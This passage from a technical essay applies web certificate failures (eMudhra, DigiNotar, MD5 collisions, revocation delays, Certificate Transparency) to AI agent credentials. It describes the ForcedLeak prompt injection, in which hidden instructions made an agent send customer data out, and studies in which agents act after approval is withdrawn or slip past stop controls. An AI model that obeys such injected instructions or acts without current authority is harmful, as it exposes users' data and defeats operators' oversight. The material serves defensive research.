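| 20 October | Microsoft | Blocked them on its platforms |
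| 20 October | Mozilla | Announced the compromise and removed the eMudhra root from the list that other software copies |

Apple blocked twelve certificates because each of the six website intermediates had two, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo. Apple's systems had never trusted the two software-signing intermediates, according to its *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026).

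Even before the blocks, an attacker could not have used a forged certificate from any of the eight intermediates against Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari. These browsers require website certificates to appear in Certificate Transparency (CT) logs, the public records of issued certificates, and the logs contained none from those intermediates.

Much other software has no such requirement. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), Python, Node, Go, Java, git and package managers. By default they trust the roots in a file on disk, and check neither CT logs nor revocation. Some of this software went on trusting the keys after eMudhra revoked them. Even on a Mac with Apple's block in place, tools such as curl and git could accept the compromised certificates, because they use a separate file. AI agents that run code rely on the same tools to install packages and call online services. An attacker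 would also have had to intercept the agent's connection, but could then have impersonated any server the agent tried to reach.

Nobody knows whether anyone did this. eMudhra said that none of the eight intermediates had issued certificates to customers, and India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use by 21 October. Neither statement is strong evidence against forgery. A forger would have worked on his own computer, so the forged certificates would not appear in eMudhra's records, and he would have had no reason to log a certificate he meant to use against software that ignores the logs. Helme points out that a key theft has a particular thief and date, whereas these keys were effectively public for about seventeen months.

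### How an intruder used DigiNotar's keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. Its keys had normal strength and were stored in hardware modules, yet in 2011 an intruder signed hundreds of false certificates with them. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012.

The intruder broke in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software and spent the next two weeks working through the internal network to the machines that issued certificates. Fox-IT found that the intruder had gained control of all eight CA servers. Its interim report of September 2011 noted that these servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's username and password gave access to them all. A hardware module protects a private key from copying, but while the key is active the module signs whatever the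 CA's software sends it, so the intruder didn't need to extract the keys. The intruder issued the first false certificates on 10 July, including one that covered every address under google.com.

Fox-IT counted at least 531 false certificates, including some for domains belonging to Google, Skype, Mozilla and the CIA. It could not determine the total because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering.

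Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections in Iran. Browsers of the time often checked with the issuing CA that a certificate was still valid, and DigiNotar's server recorded these checks. In August it recorded checks on the false Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian. Those users had probably connected to the interceptor's server while trying to reach Gmail, and the interceptor could have read their mail and passwords.

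An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack in late August by asking on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had a short built-in list of the CAs allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browsers without that list accepted the certificate, and Chrome would have accepted a similar one for most other companies' sites.

DigiNotar had known about the intrusion since 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it could find and brought in a security firm, but did not tell the browser makers or the public. It missed the Google certificate, which remained valid until 29 August. Browsers removed DigiNotar from their trust stores soon afterwards, and the company went bankrupt in September.

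An intruder could obtain signatures from an agent system in the same way, because its issuers must sign automatically all day. Even if a policy engine kept its key in the best available hardware, an intruder who controlled the engine's server could have it sign a permit for any payment. A company that accepts agent credentials from an outside issuer also depends on that issuer to report a break-in. The issuer may stay silent, as DigiNotar did, and may have commercial reasons to do so.

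### Errors in checking applicants

A CA can also certify the wrong party even when its keys and servers are secure. Before it issues an ordinary website certificate, it checks whether the applicant controls the domain. In one permitted method, the domain's owner publishes a contact email address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and the CA sends a code to that address.

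In April 2025 a researcher showed on Mozilla's bug tracker that the CA SSL.com had implemented this method wrongly. The researcher set up a test domain and published a contact address for it at aliyun.com, where the Chinese company Alibaba offers email accounts to the public. When the researcher entered the code emailed to that address, SSL.com's system should have approved only the test domain. It also approved aliyun.com and issued the researcher a certificate for it. SSL.com revoked the certificate, switched the method off and found ten more certificates issued through the same error.

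An issuer that certifies suppliers' keys would need a test like this, and an emailed code is easy to run. If the issuer's software had the same bug as SSL.com's, a fraudster with a mailbox at a supplier's email provider could get a certificate for the provider itself. Every later signature check would succeed, because the error occurred before the issuer signed anything.

Mistakes like this are more common than break-ins. Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019), in *A Complete Study of P.K.I.*, gathered more than 1,300 reports of problems at CAs and examined 379 in detail. They attributed 91 to software bugs, 69 to CAs misreading or not knowing the rules, 52 to deliberate choices such as putting sales ahead of the rules, and 37 to human error. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often CAs certify impostors, because it includes many formatting violations that put nobody at risk. It also ends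 in 2019, before several changes to how CAs check domains. It is more useful as a guide to causes, very few of which involve weak cryptography.

### Why any trusted issuer can certify any name

The false Google certificate from DigiNotar worked even though Google was not a DigiNotar customer, because a browser that follows a chain to a trusted root does not normally check whether the website's owner chose that CA. A CA can certify any domain using any root it has in the trust store, and using most of the intermediates beneath that root. A small Croatian CA could therefore issue false certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service run by the American company Cloudflare.

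A domain's owner can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to certify the domain, and since 2017 CAs have had to check this record before issuing a certificate. This check helps when an applicant tries to deceive an honest CA. But browsers do not check the record, so it does not stop an intruder who controls a CA's server or key.

The risk therefore grows with the number of issuers. Suppose that a verifier accepts *n* issuers, and that each has a probability *p* of a serious failure in a given year. One issuer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, all *n* do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one fails is

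1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each issuer independently has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39% with 100 issuers and 1.5% with three. Over ten years, those chances rise to 99% and 14%. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) counts 43 CA owners in Chrome's root program in December 2026. At the same failure rate, the chance of at least one failure among them is 19% a year, or roughly one failure every five years.

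Nobody has measured *p*, and it surely differs between issuers. One careless issuer with a 5% chance of failure adds about as much risk as ten with 0.5% each.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because CAs buy the same hardware modules, run the same software and use the same algorithms. In 2019 several CAs, including Apple's and Google's, found that a default setting in a shared software package had made their serial numbers one bit too short. For a given *p*, shared causes make it less likely that at least one issuer fails in a year, but more likely that many fail together. In the extreme case, where all 100 issuers fail together or not at all, the annual chance of a failure drops from 39% to 0.5%, but that failure would leave the verifier with no sound issuer. The eMudhra case shows another kind of dependence. Sectigo's own keys were fine, but software that trusted only Sectigo's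 root would still have accepted certificates signed with the number 4.

Verifiers can reduce *n* for each name without reducing the total number of issuers. The certificate standard by Cooper and colleagues includes name constraints, a field in a CA's certificate that limits the names it may certify. If a supplier's CA may certify only names under supplier.example, someone who steals its key can impersonate only that supplier. Such limits suit few public CAs, because they sell to customers everywhere. In 2013, after an intermediate CA under the French government's CA had certified Google's domains, Google restricted Chrome to accepting the government's CA only for French national domains such as .fr.

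A company can go further and have its agents' verifier trust only a private root that the company runs, which reduces *n* to one. On the illustrative figures, this is a better choice than trusting all 43 public CAs until the company's own issuer is almost 39 times as likely to fail in a year as a typical public CA.

The comparison leaves out how long a failure lasts. Wayne could test eMudhra's keys because the certificates were public, and Mozilla had a team ready to act on the report. No outside researchers examine an internal issuer's certificates, and often no auditor does either. A private root also covers only the company's own people and agents. To check invoices signed by suppliers or statements signed by banks, the company must either register the signers' keys one by one or accept their issuers, which raises *n* again.

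### Correct certificates that still mislead

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky under the name "Stripe, Inc". The payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware, but US companies in different states can share a name. Carroll then applied to the CA Comodo for an extended validation certificate, a more expensive kind for which the CA checks that the applicant is a legally registered company. Comodo made the check and issued the certificate. Carroll reports in *Extended Validation is Broken* that incorporation cost $100 and the certificate $77.

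Browsers at the time displayed a site's verified company name beside its web address, and Safari displayed it in place of the address. Visitors to Carroll's site therefore saw "Stripe, Inc" there. The name was accurate, and Comodo had certified the right party under its rules, but visitors took the name to mean a different company. Comodo later revoked the certificate, and browsers have since stopped displaying company names so prominently.

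The invoice fraudster could copy this. He registers a company under the supplier's name in another jurisdiction, gets a genuine certificate for it and signs an invoice that asks for payment to his own account. A verifier that compares the name on the certificate with the name in the customer's supplier records will find a match. The customer could instead record each supplier's registration number or public key. With the public key on file, however, the verifier no longer needs the certificate to identify the signer, and the protection depends on whoever entered the key.

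A trusted domain name can also pass to someone else. In September 2025 researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed an attack, called ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to an O'Reilly article, an attacker could hide instructions in the description field of a sales enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. Salesforce restricted where the agent could send data to an allowlist of trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers registered it for about five dollars.

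A certificate check would not have caught the change of owner. The researchers now controlled the domain, and any CA that tested for control would have been right to issue them a certificate. The allowlist entry was out of date. Whoever wrote it had trusted a particular organisation but had recorded only its domain name. A signed grant that lets an agent send data to a named domain has the same weakness for as long as the grant lasts.

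### Forging signatures without stealing a key

In all of these cases, the mathematics behind the signatures still works. If the mathematics fails, an attacker can forge the signature of an issuer that has made no mistakes.

The web has had one such failure, in the hash function MD5. A CA signs the digest of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same digest, the signature on one is also valid on the other. By 2004 researchers could construct pairs of files with the same MD5 digest. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues prepared two certificates with matching digests, an ordinary one for a website they owned and one that marked its holder as a CA. They got a commercial CA that still used MD5 to sign the ordinary one, then copied the signature onto the other. This gave them an intermediate CA certificate that browsers accepted, although no CA had agreed to create it.

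The makers of Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in the Middle East in 2012, used the same technique against Microsoft. One neglected Microsoft licensing service was still signing certificates with MD5, although the hash function's weakness had been public for years. This allowed Flame's makers to obtain one of these certificates and use a collision to produce a different certificate that could sign software. Flame could then present itself to other computers on a network as a Windows update from Microsoft.

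In 2026, attacks found with AI raised the question again. Hurst reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House cyber director's office and the civilian cyber agency CISA said, without naming an algorithm, that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in use. Mozilla described a significant advance in attacking at least one widely deployed public-key system with classical methods, which need no quantum computer.

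The next day Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CA keys on the P-256 elliptic curve. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives only "increased urgency" as the reason and does not mention an attack on P-256. Hurst thinks the rule supports the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had read the agency's advice as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves in general.

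The change is disruptive enough to suggest that Google takes the danger seriously. By Chrome's count, about a quarter of unexpired web certificates depend on a P-256 CA key, and Hurst found that most of these come from Google's own CA. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, is not affected because its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-384.

If attackers could compute P-256 private keys from public ones, every CA using the curve would be in eMudhra's position, however careful its key ceremonies had been. The CAs' failures would no longer be even roughly independent, and a company with a single private root on P-256 would be as exposed as one that trusted a hundred roots. Chrome's deadline does not apply to private CAs that an organisation has added itself, so that company would also get no warning from Chrome.

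Signed records would also lose value. An auditor examining a payment order after such a break couldn't tell from the signature alone whether the manager signed it last year or a forger signed and backdated it yesterday. The company would need other evidence that the record existed before the break, such as a copy deposited with an outside party.

### Agent designs that assume an honest issuer

Some proposals for agent credentials leave CA failures out of their threat model. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) gives each agent a certificate that contains a hash of its complete set of tools. If the agent acquires a new tool, the hash no longer matches and the verifier refuses access. Zhou considers an attacker who controls the network, creates rogue agents and takes over some existing ones. The attacker cannot forge signatures, find hash collisions or compromise any participant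 that is not an agent, including the CAs and the people and organisations that grant agents their authority.

This assumption is common in proofs about security protocols, but it limits what the results cover. One of Zhou's twelve attacks is a fabricated chain of certificates, which the design prevents by checking the signature at every level. If an issuer had a private key of 4, an attacker could sign a certificate for a rogue agent with any set of tools that issuer was allowed to approve. The signatures would verify, the hash would match the tools, and the verifier would grant access unless someone had already noticed the problem and revoked the issuer's certificate.

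Zhou's design would limit the damage from a stolen intermediate key. Each certificate limits how sensitive a credential its holder can use and how far the holder can delegate, and no certificate further down the chain may exceed those limits. A thief who stole the key of an intermediate that may approve only low-risk agents could not use it to create a high-risk one. The design would not limit a compromised root in this way, because the root has no certificate above it.

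## Revocation: withdrawing trust in time

The finance manager who resigned last week still has a certificate that is valid for months. The third premise is that issuers withdraw such credentials, and verifiers stop accepting them, before anyone misuses them. For that to happen, someone has to notice that a credential should be withdrawn, the issuer has to publish the revocation, and every verifier has to receive it. On the web, researchers have measured long delays at each stage.

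### How browsers check for revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. A CA publishes a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, and each certificate contains the address of the relevant list. The browser downloads the whole file to look for one serial number, and can keep the file until the expiry date written in it. These files can be large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB and that some lists reached 76 MB.

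The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check whether a single certificate has been revoked. The CA's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser can reuse, typically for some days. The user has to wait for the answer, and the CA learns which site the user is visiting. Stapling avoids both drawbacks because the website's server fetches the signed answer in advance and sends it with the certificate. The original form of stapling covers only the website's certificate, not the intermediate certificates above it.

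Sometimes a browser asks a CA whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, perhaps because the CA's server is down. The certificate standard gives such a certificate the status "undetermined" but doesn't specify what the browser should do next. Most browser makers chose to soft-fail, accepting the certificate anyway. Otherwise an outage at one CA would have cut users off from all its customers' sites, and they would have blamed the browser.

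Soft-failing is reasonable when an accident prevents the CA's answer from arriving, but it makes the check useless against an attacker. To use a stolen website key, a thief has to get between the user and the real site, for example by running a café's wireless network. From there he can block the browser's request to the CA, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate. Stapling doesn't help, because the thief's server can leave the answer out. It can also send a "good" answer that the CA signed before the revocation, if that answer hasn't expired.

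### Heartbleed and the browsers of 2015

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a one-byte message, claim it was 64 KB long, and get back 64 KB of the server's memory, which might include its private key. OpenSSL did not log these messages. Site owners couldn't tell whether anyone had taken their keys, so they all needed to patch the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old one.

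In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues treated the bug as a natural experiment, since every affected owner had the same reason to act from the same day. They used roughly weekly scans of the internet to collect 628,692 valid certificates for domains among the million most popular, and identified those that vulnerable servers had used. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. When owners did get a new certificate, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so a thief could have kept using the old key.

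The delay came from administrators, who had to decide to act and then do the work by hand. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement. The CAs did not cause the delay, because they had updated more than 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day.

Liu and colleagues then studied revocation all the way to the browser. In 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015, they found about 5 million valid website certificates. CAs had revoked more than 8% of them. Another 4,384 certificates listed no usable address for either kind of check, so no browser could have discovered whether they were revoked.

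The researchers also ran 244 test configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it could not find out whether that certificate had been revoked. Chrome relied mainly on a list that Google compiled and sent to it, which contained 0.35% of all revocations. The browsers have changed since, but the study shows that for years a CA could revoke a certificate correctly with no effect on most users.

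### Choosing a revocation date for signed software

Revocation is harder for software, because people keep running a program long after its publisher signed it. On Windows, a publisher can ask an independent service to timestamp the signature. The signature then stays valid after the certificate expires, because the timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. When a CA revokes a code-signing certificate, it sets a revocation date, and Windows continues to accept programs with earlier timestamps.

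Suppose a publisher gets a certificate in January, a thief copies the key and signs malware in March, and the CA finds out in June. If the CA sets the revocation date to June, the malware's signature stays valid. If it chooses January, it also invalidates the signatures on every genuine program the publisher has released since then, including programs customers depend on. A date in March would stop the malware and spare the earliest releases, but the CA often doesn't know when the thief first used the key.

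Using seven datasets, Doowon Kim and colleagues found in *The Broken Shield* (2018) that CAs had set some revocation dates too late, so signed malware remained valid even after revocation. Some revocations also failed to reach users' computers. A company whose agents load signed skills must likewise decide how far back to revoke when someone steals a publisher's key. It can disable every skill the publisher has signed, or keep the older ones and risk missing a malicious skill that the thief signed early.

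### Pushed lists and shorter lifetimes

Browser makers now collect revocations and send them to the browser in advance, rather than relying on a network request at the moment of connection. An attacker on a café network can therefore no longer suppress the check by blocking one request. Chrome blocked the eMudhra keys this way. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the block covered every certificate for those keys, and users did not have to update or restart the browser.

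Chrome's list is selective, but Firefox's system, CRLite, aims to cover every revocation. Mozilla takes the certificates recorded in Certificate Transparency logs, collects the revocation lists and compresses the result into a small filter that the browser can search locally. An ordinary filter of this kind sometimes reports a good certificate as revoked. Because Mozilla knows the full set of logged certificates, it can find those errors and encode corrections before sending the filter out. Mozilla switched CRLite on for desktop users in 2025.

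OCSP is in decline. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly because the queries revealed people's browsing to the CA. It now publishes revocation lists, which browser makers can process in bulk.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, which limits the harm when revocation fails. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days. The forum's rules let CAs issue such short-lived certificates without any means of revocation, on the reasoning that they will expire before revocation would have much effect.

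A short certificate lifetime protects against the theft of a website's key, but not a CA's key, because someone who signs with a CA's key also chooses the certificate's dates. Some of the certificates made with eMudhra's keys were valid for more than two years. Chrome would reject a certificate that long, but software that enforces no maximum would accept it.

### Who still accepted the eMudhra keys

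Blocks in the main browsers did not protect other software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, published two measurements of the aftermath in *4 real?* on 30 October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports the results in detail in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*.

Cloudflare first measured whether anyone was using the weak keys. From 21 October, it recorded every time a server presented its proxy software with a certificate that depended on one of them. In a week it counted about 22,000 attempted connections. About two thirds went to test sites that people had set up to check their defences, and almost all the rest went to servers whose owners had apparently made the certificates themselves. In about 160 cases the certificate named someone else's domain. Cloudflare found no sign of interception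 in these, and the mismatched names would have made the certificate check fail anyway. Even so, this monitoring could easily have missed a targeted attack.

These connections show how quickly people began using the keys. Someone forged one certificate on 20 October, less than an hour after the report became public on Mozilla's bug tracker. The connections do not show how much software still trusted the keys.

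For the second measurement, Cloudflare ran about 50 million probes through its bot-screening pages to test whether each visitor's software would accept a certificate chain built on a weak key. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected it. Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages, accepted it in roughly 30–40% of probes, and automated clients in the traffic of large networks accepted it in more than half. The sample contains far too many bots to represent internet users in general, but the figures for automated clients are more relevant to agents. Patching started quickly, then slowed noticeably.

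Much of this software has no team that can push a block to it. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* notes that servers, containers and apps need patching by hand. Talsec's *eMudhra CA key compromise* (2026) reports that older versions of the security kit Talsec sells to app developers contain their own list of CAs and still trust the eMudhra root when sending logs. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) had found no fix from Apple for the Mac's built-in git and curl by 2 November, two weeks after Apple began blocking the certificates elsewhere.

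### How much a stolen credential can do

The damage from a stolen credential depends on how fast the thief can use it and how long it keeps working. Let *r* be the rate of actions, *L* the time left before the credential expires, *D* the time until someone detects the theft, and *P* the time from detection until verifiers refuse the credential, including any delay by the issuer. Then

harmful actions ≤ r × min(L, D + P)

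The credential works until it expires or its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. The table gives the limits for an agent that makes six tool calls a minute, in two cases. In the first, nobody notices the theft. In the second, the company notices after two hours, and its verifiers start refusing the credential half an hour later.

| Credential lifetime | Nobody notices | Refused after 2.5 hours |
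|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 900 |
| 47 days | 406,080 | 900 |

Faster revocation makes no difference to the ten-minute credential, which expires long before anyone reacts. It helps a great deal with the 47-day credential, but only if someone detects the theft, and detection is often the longest part of the delay. Chrome blocked eMudhra's keys within hours of the report, but eMudhra had created them almost eighteen months earlier.

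The formula is easy to misapply. A thief may make calls much faster than six a minute, or use copies of the credential in parallel, so *r* is a limit only if the verifier enforces it. *L* is also misleading if the thief can renew the credential. An attacker who controls the agent's server can request a new ten-minute token every ten minutes, as the agent does, so *L* becomes the lifetime of whatever entitles the agent to new tokens, which may be a key that lasts a year. The formula also gives the number of actions, not the size of the loss. If a grant allows payments of up to €50,000 each, sixty of them could cost the company €3 million.

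Revocation also doesn't undo harm already done. Once the payment system has sent money to the fraudster's account, revoking every credential involved won't bring it back unless a bank agrees to return it. Similarly, revoking a false certificate on the web doesn't recover the passwords an interceptor has already read. But an agent with access to payments can do irreversible harm in a single call.

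In *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), an institution signs the tokens that let its agents act at other institutions, and verifiers use a registry to check which keys belong to whom. If someone steals an institution's key, verifiers cannot distinguish the thief's tokens from genuine ones until the registry revokes the key. Fernandez calls the time between compromise and revocation "an irrecoverable exposure interval" because the protocol cannot reverse actions completed during it.

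Under the protocol, verifiers check each token when an agent presents it and, unlike Windows, refuse every token from a revoked key, regardless of when the institution signed it. This avoids the problem of choosing a date. It also causes little disruption, because an institution can reissue a short-lived token in moments, whereas its customers can't easily replace software they depend on. But each verifier is protected only once it receives the revocation, so one that cannot reach the registry may keep accepting tokens signed with a stolen key. The protocol also issues a separate single-use permit for each approved action, so a thief who intercepts one permit can use it for at most one action.

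### Approvals that lapse before the action

A verifier with up-to-date information can still check too early. Suppose the finance manager approves a payment at 10:00, then spots the wrong account number and withdraws her approval at 10:02. If the payment system checks the approval at 10:00 but sends the money at 10:04, the check passes and the money goes to the wrong account.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected security advisories for gaps of this kind that vendors had fixed. In one, the agent product OpenClaw ran a queued action even though the operator had tightened the policy since approving it. Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents built on five models would notice such changes themselves. The agents worked through 18 tasks under instructions that permitted them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through,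 the test withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
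| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused to answer some of the requests. The no-signal column partly reflects the design of the test, since in many of those runs the agent had no way to learn of the change, so the other columns are better evidence of how the models behave. The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for itself. It used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 of 36 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice column, the notice came too late because the model had already sent the final request together with the preparatory one.

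Ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change to a customer's record. Four of the five models still made the change in all three runs, and the benchmark's own scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

His remedy is commit-time authorization, in which the component that makes an action permanent, such as the payment system, checks the approval in the same indivisible step as the action. In the example, the payment system would look up the approval at 10:04 as part of the database operation that sends the money, so nobody could withdraw it between the check and the payment. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this took on average less than a millisecond longer than direct authorization, on a path of about 50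 milliseconds.

An indivisible step is simple when one system holds both the approval and the money. If the company keeps the approvals and a bank makes the payments, neither can lock the other's database. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a signed permit for one exact action that works once and expires soon. The approval service issues it after a final check, and the bank uses it up when making the payment. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each party's clock is within ε of the true time, the bank can act on it at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a five-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds. If the manager withdraws her approval in that time, the payment can still go through. Preventing this would require reservations that the company can cancel, or a commit that both systems coordinate.

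### Stop commands that arrive too late

Operators can also try to halt the agent itself, using controls in agent-building frameworks such as a pause for human approval, a cancel command or a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether anything could still happen after one of these controls took effect. He wrote small programs without a language model, so that any failure would be the framework's, and ran them on six frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

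Five of the six frameworks can pause an action for approval. But when an agent requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, all five hold that one back and carry out the other without waiting. Suppose an agent requests approval for a payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way. The manager can reject the payment, but the email has already gone. Reacting faster would not help her, because the framework sends the email before it shows her the request.

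Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval went ahead.

Cancelling a run was unreliable too. In every Python framework Khan tested, a tool running in a separate worker thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In some frameworks, the tool could also finish its action after a time limit had passed.

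The frequency of this problem depends on how often a model requests actions together. On tasks that Khan wrote to provoke it, GPT-4o did so in 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. When he connected live models to an unmodified framework, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, including every run in which the model produced the risky combination and no others. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear. An attacker could trigger it with a prompt injection that asks for both actions together.

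Agent protocols guarantee little more. *Airlock* (2026) compares their controls. Under MCP, which connects agents to tools, the recipient of a cancel request may ignore it. Under A2A, through which agents give each other tasks, cancellation is attempted "but success is not guaranteed". An A2A operator who wants to stop everything has to list the tasks and cancel each one.

Unlike telling an agent to stop, revoking its credential halts the system whatever the model produces, because ordinary software enforces the revocation (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Khan's own fix follows the same principle. A gate outside the framework holds every action until the operator decides, and refuses any action that arrives after a cancellation. The gate blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond per action. It controls only the actions that pass through it, so an agent with a second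 route to the payment system could still use that route.

### The cost of refusing without an answer

A verifier fails closed if it refuses every credential whose current status it cannot confirm. This avoids the weakness of soft-failing in browsers, but it makes the agent depend on the revocation service. Suppose a tool call needs answers from three independent services, each available 99.9% of the time. All three would be available at once about 99.7% of the time, so the agent would be blocked for about 26 hours a year. An attacker who can't forge anything could also stop the company's payments by flooding one of the services with traffic.

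Browser makers made the same objection for the web. Liu and colleagues replied that revocation answers are easy to copy and cache, so the services could be spread over many servers, and that failing closed would put pressure on CAs whose services were unreliable. Their argument is weaker between companies, where the verifier has to rely on someone else's service, than inside a single company, which controls both the verifier and the revocation record and can keep them on the same network.

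Short lifetimes are a delayed form of failing closed, so they don't avoid this choice. If an agent's token lasts ten minutes, the agent has to reach the issuer at least every ten minutes or stop working. If it renews after five minutes, an outage of under five minutes has no effect, but one of over ten minutes stops every agent that relies on the issuer. Shortening the lifetime therefore reduces both how long a thief can use a stolen token and how long honest agents can keep working during an outage.

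Interruptions also affect issuers and can make them reluctant to revoke. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it rechecked domain owners' restrictions on which CAs may certify them. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates but revoked only 1.7 million, because many sites had not replaced theirs and their visitors would have seen a warning. An issuer of agent credentials would face similar pressure if revoking one would halt a customer's payments on the last day of the month.

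Agents can sometimes continue a task after a refusal. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed software bugs and then had to publish the result. When the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system, the protected system refused the request. In 11 of 12 runs, the three strongest models then published to a separately authorized test area, which the release instructions had named as a fallback. In the earlier tests, each model had a legitimate way to recover after a refusal in 42 runs, such as renewing an out-of-date condition. GPT-5.6 Sol found one in 30 of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16.

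A company can also set the rule for each kind of action. Reading the month's invoices does little harm if the manager's authority lapsed an hour ago, so the verifier could accept a recent answer during an outage. Sending money is irreversible, and a supplier can usually wait an hour, so the verifier should check the approval at the moment of payment and refuse if it gets no answer. An urgent payment, such as one that keeps a factory's power on, may justify letting the payment through without an answer, but the company has to decide that before the outage.

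## Public logs: finding false certificates after they are issued

No one can revoke a false certificate until someone notices it. Chrome's built-in list exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate in 2011, but most other domain owners had no way to find out which certificates CAs were issuing for their domains. Under Certificate Transparency (CT), a response to the DigiNotar break-in, CAs record the website certificates they issue in public logs that anyone can search.

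CT is the web's main remedy for failures of the second premise, that the issuer certified the right party. CAs can still certify the wrong party, but CT gives domain owners a chance to discover false certificates after they are issued.

### How to check a log without downloading it

A public log would be of little use if its operator could quietly delete or change entries. CT logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The operator's software hashes each one to get the digests h₁ to h₈, then joins neighbouring digests and hashes them again:

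p₁ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), p₂ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), p₃ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), p₄ = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)

q₁ = H(p₁ ‖ p₂), q₂ = H(p₃ ‖ p₄)

R = H(q₁ ‖ q₂)

The last digest, R, is the root of the tree and is unrelated to a CA's root key. It depends on all eight certificates, so changing any of them changes R. The operator signs R together with the number of entries and the time.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular certificate. For the third certificate it consists of three hashes, h₄, p₁ and q₂. Someone who has the certificate and the signed root can check the proof as follows:

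1. Hash the certificate to get h₃.
2. Combine h₃ with h₄ to get p₂.
3. Combine p₁ with p₂ to get q₁.
4. Combine q₁ with q₂ and compare the result with the signed root.

The checker never sees the other seven certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion entries has about thirty hashes.

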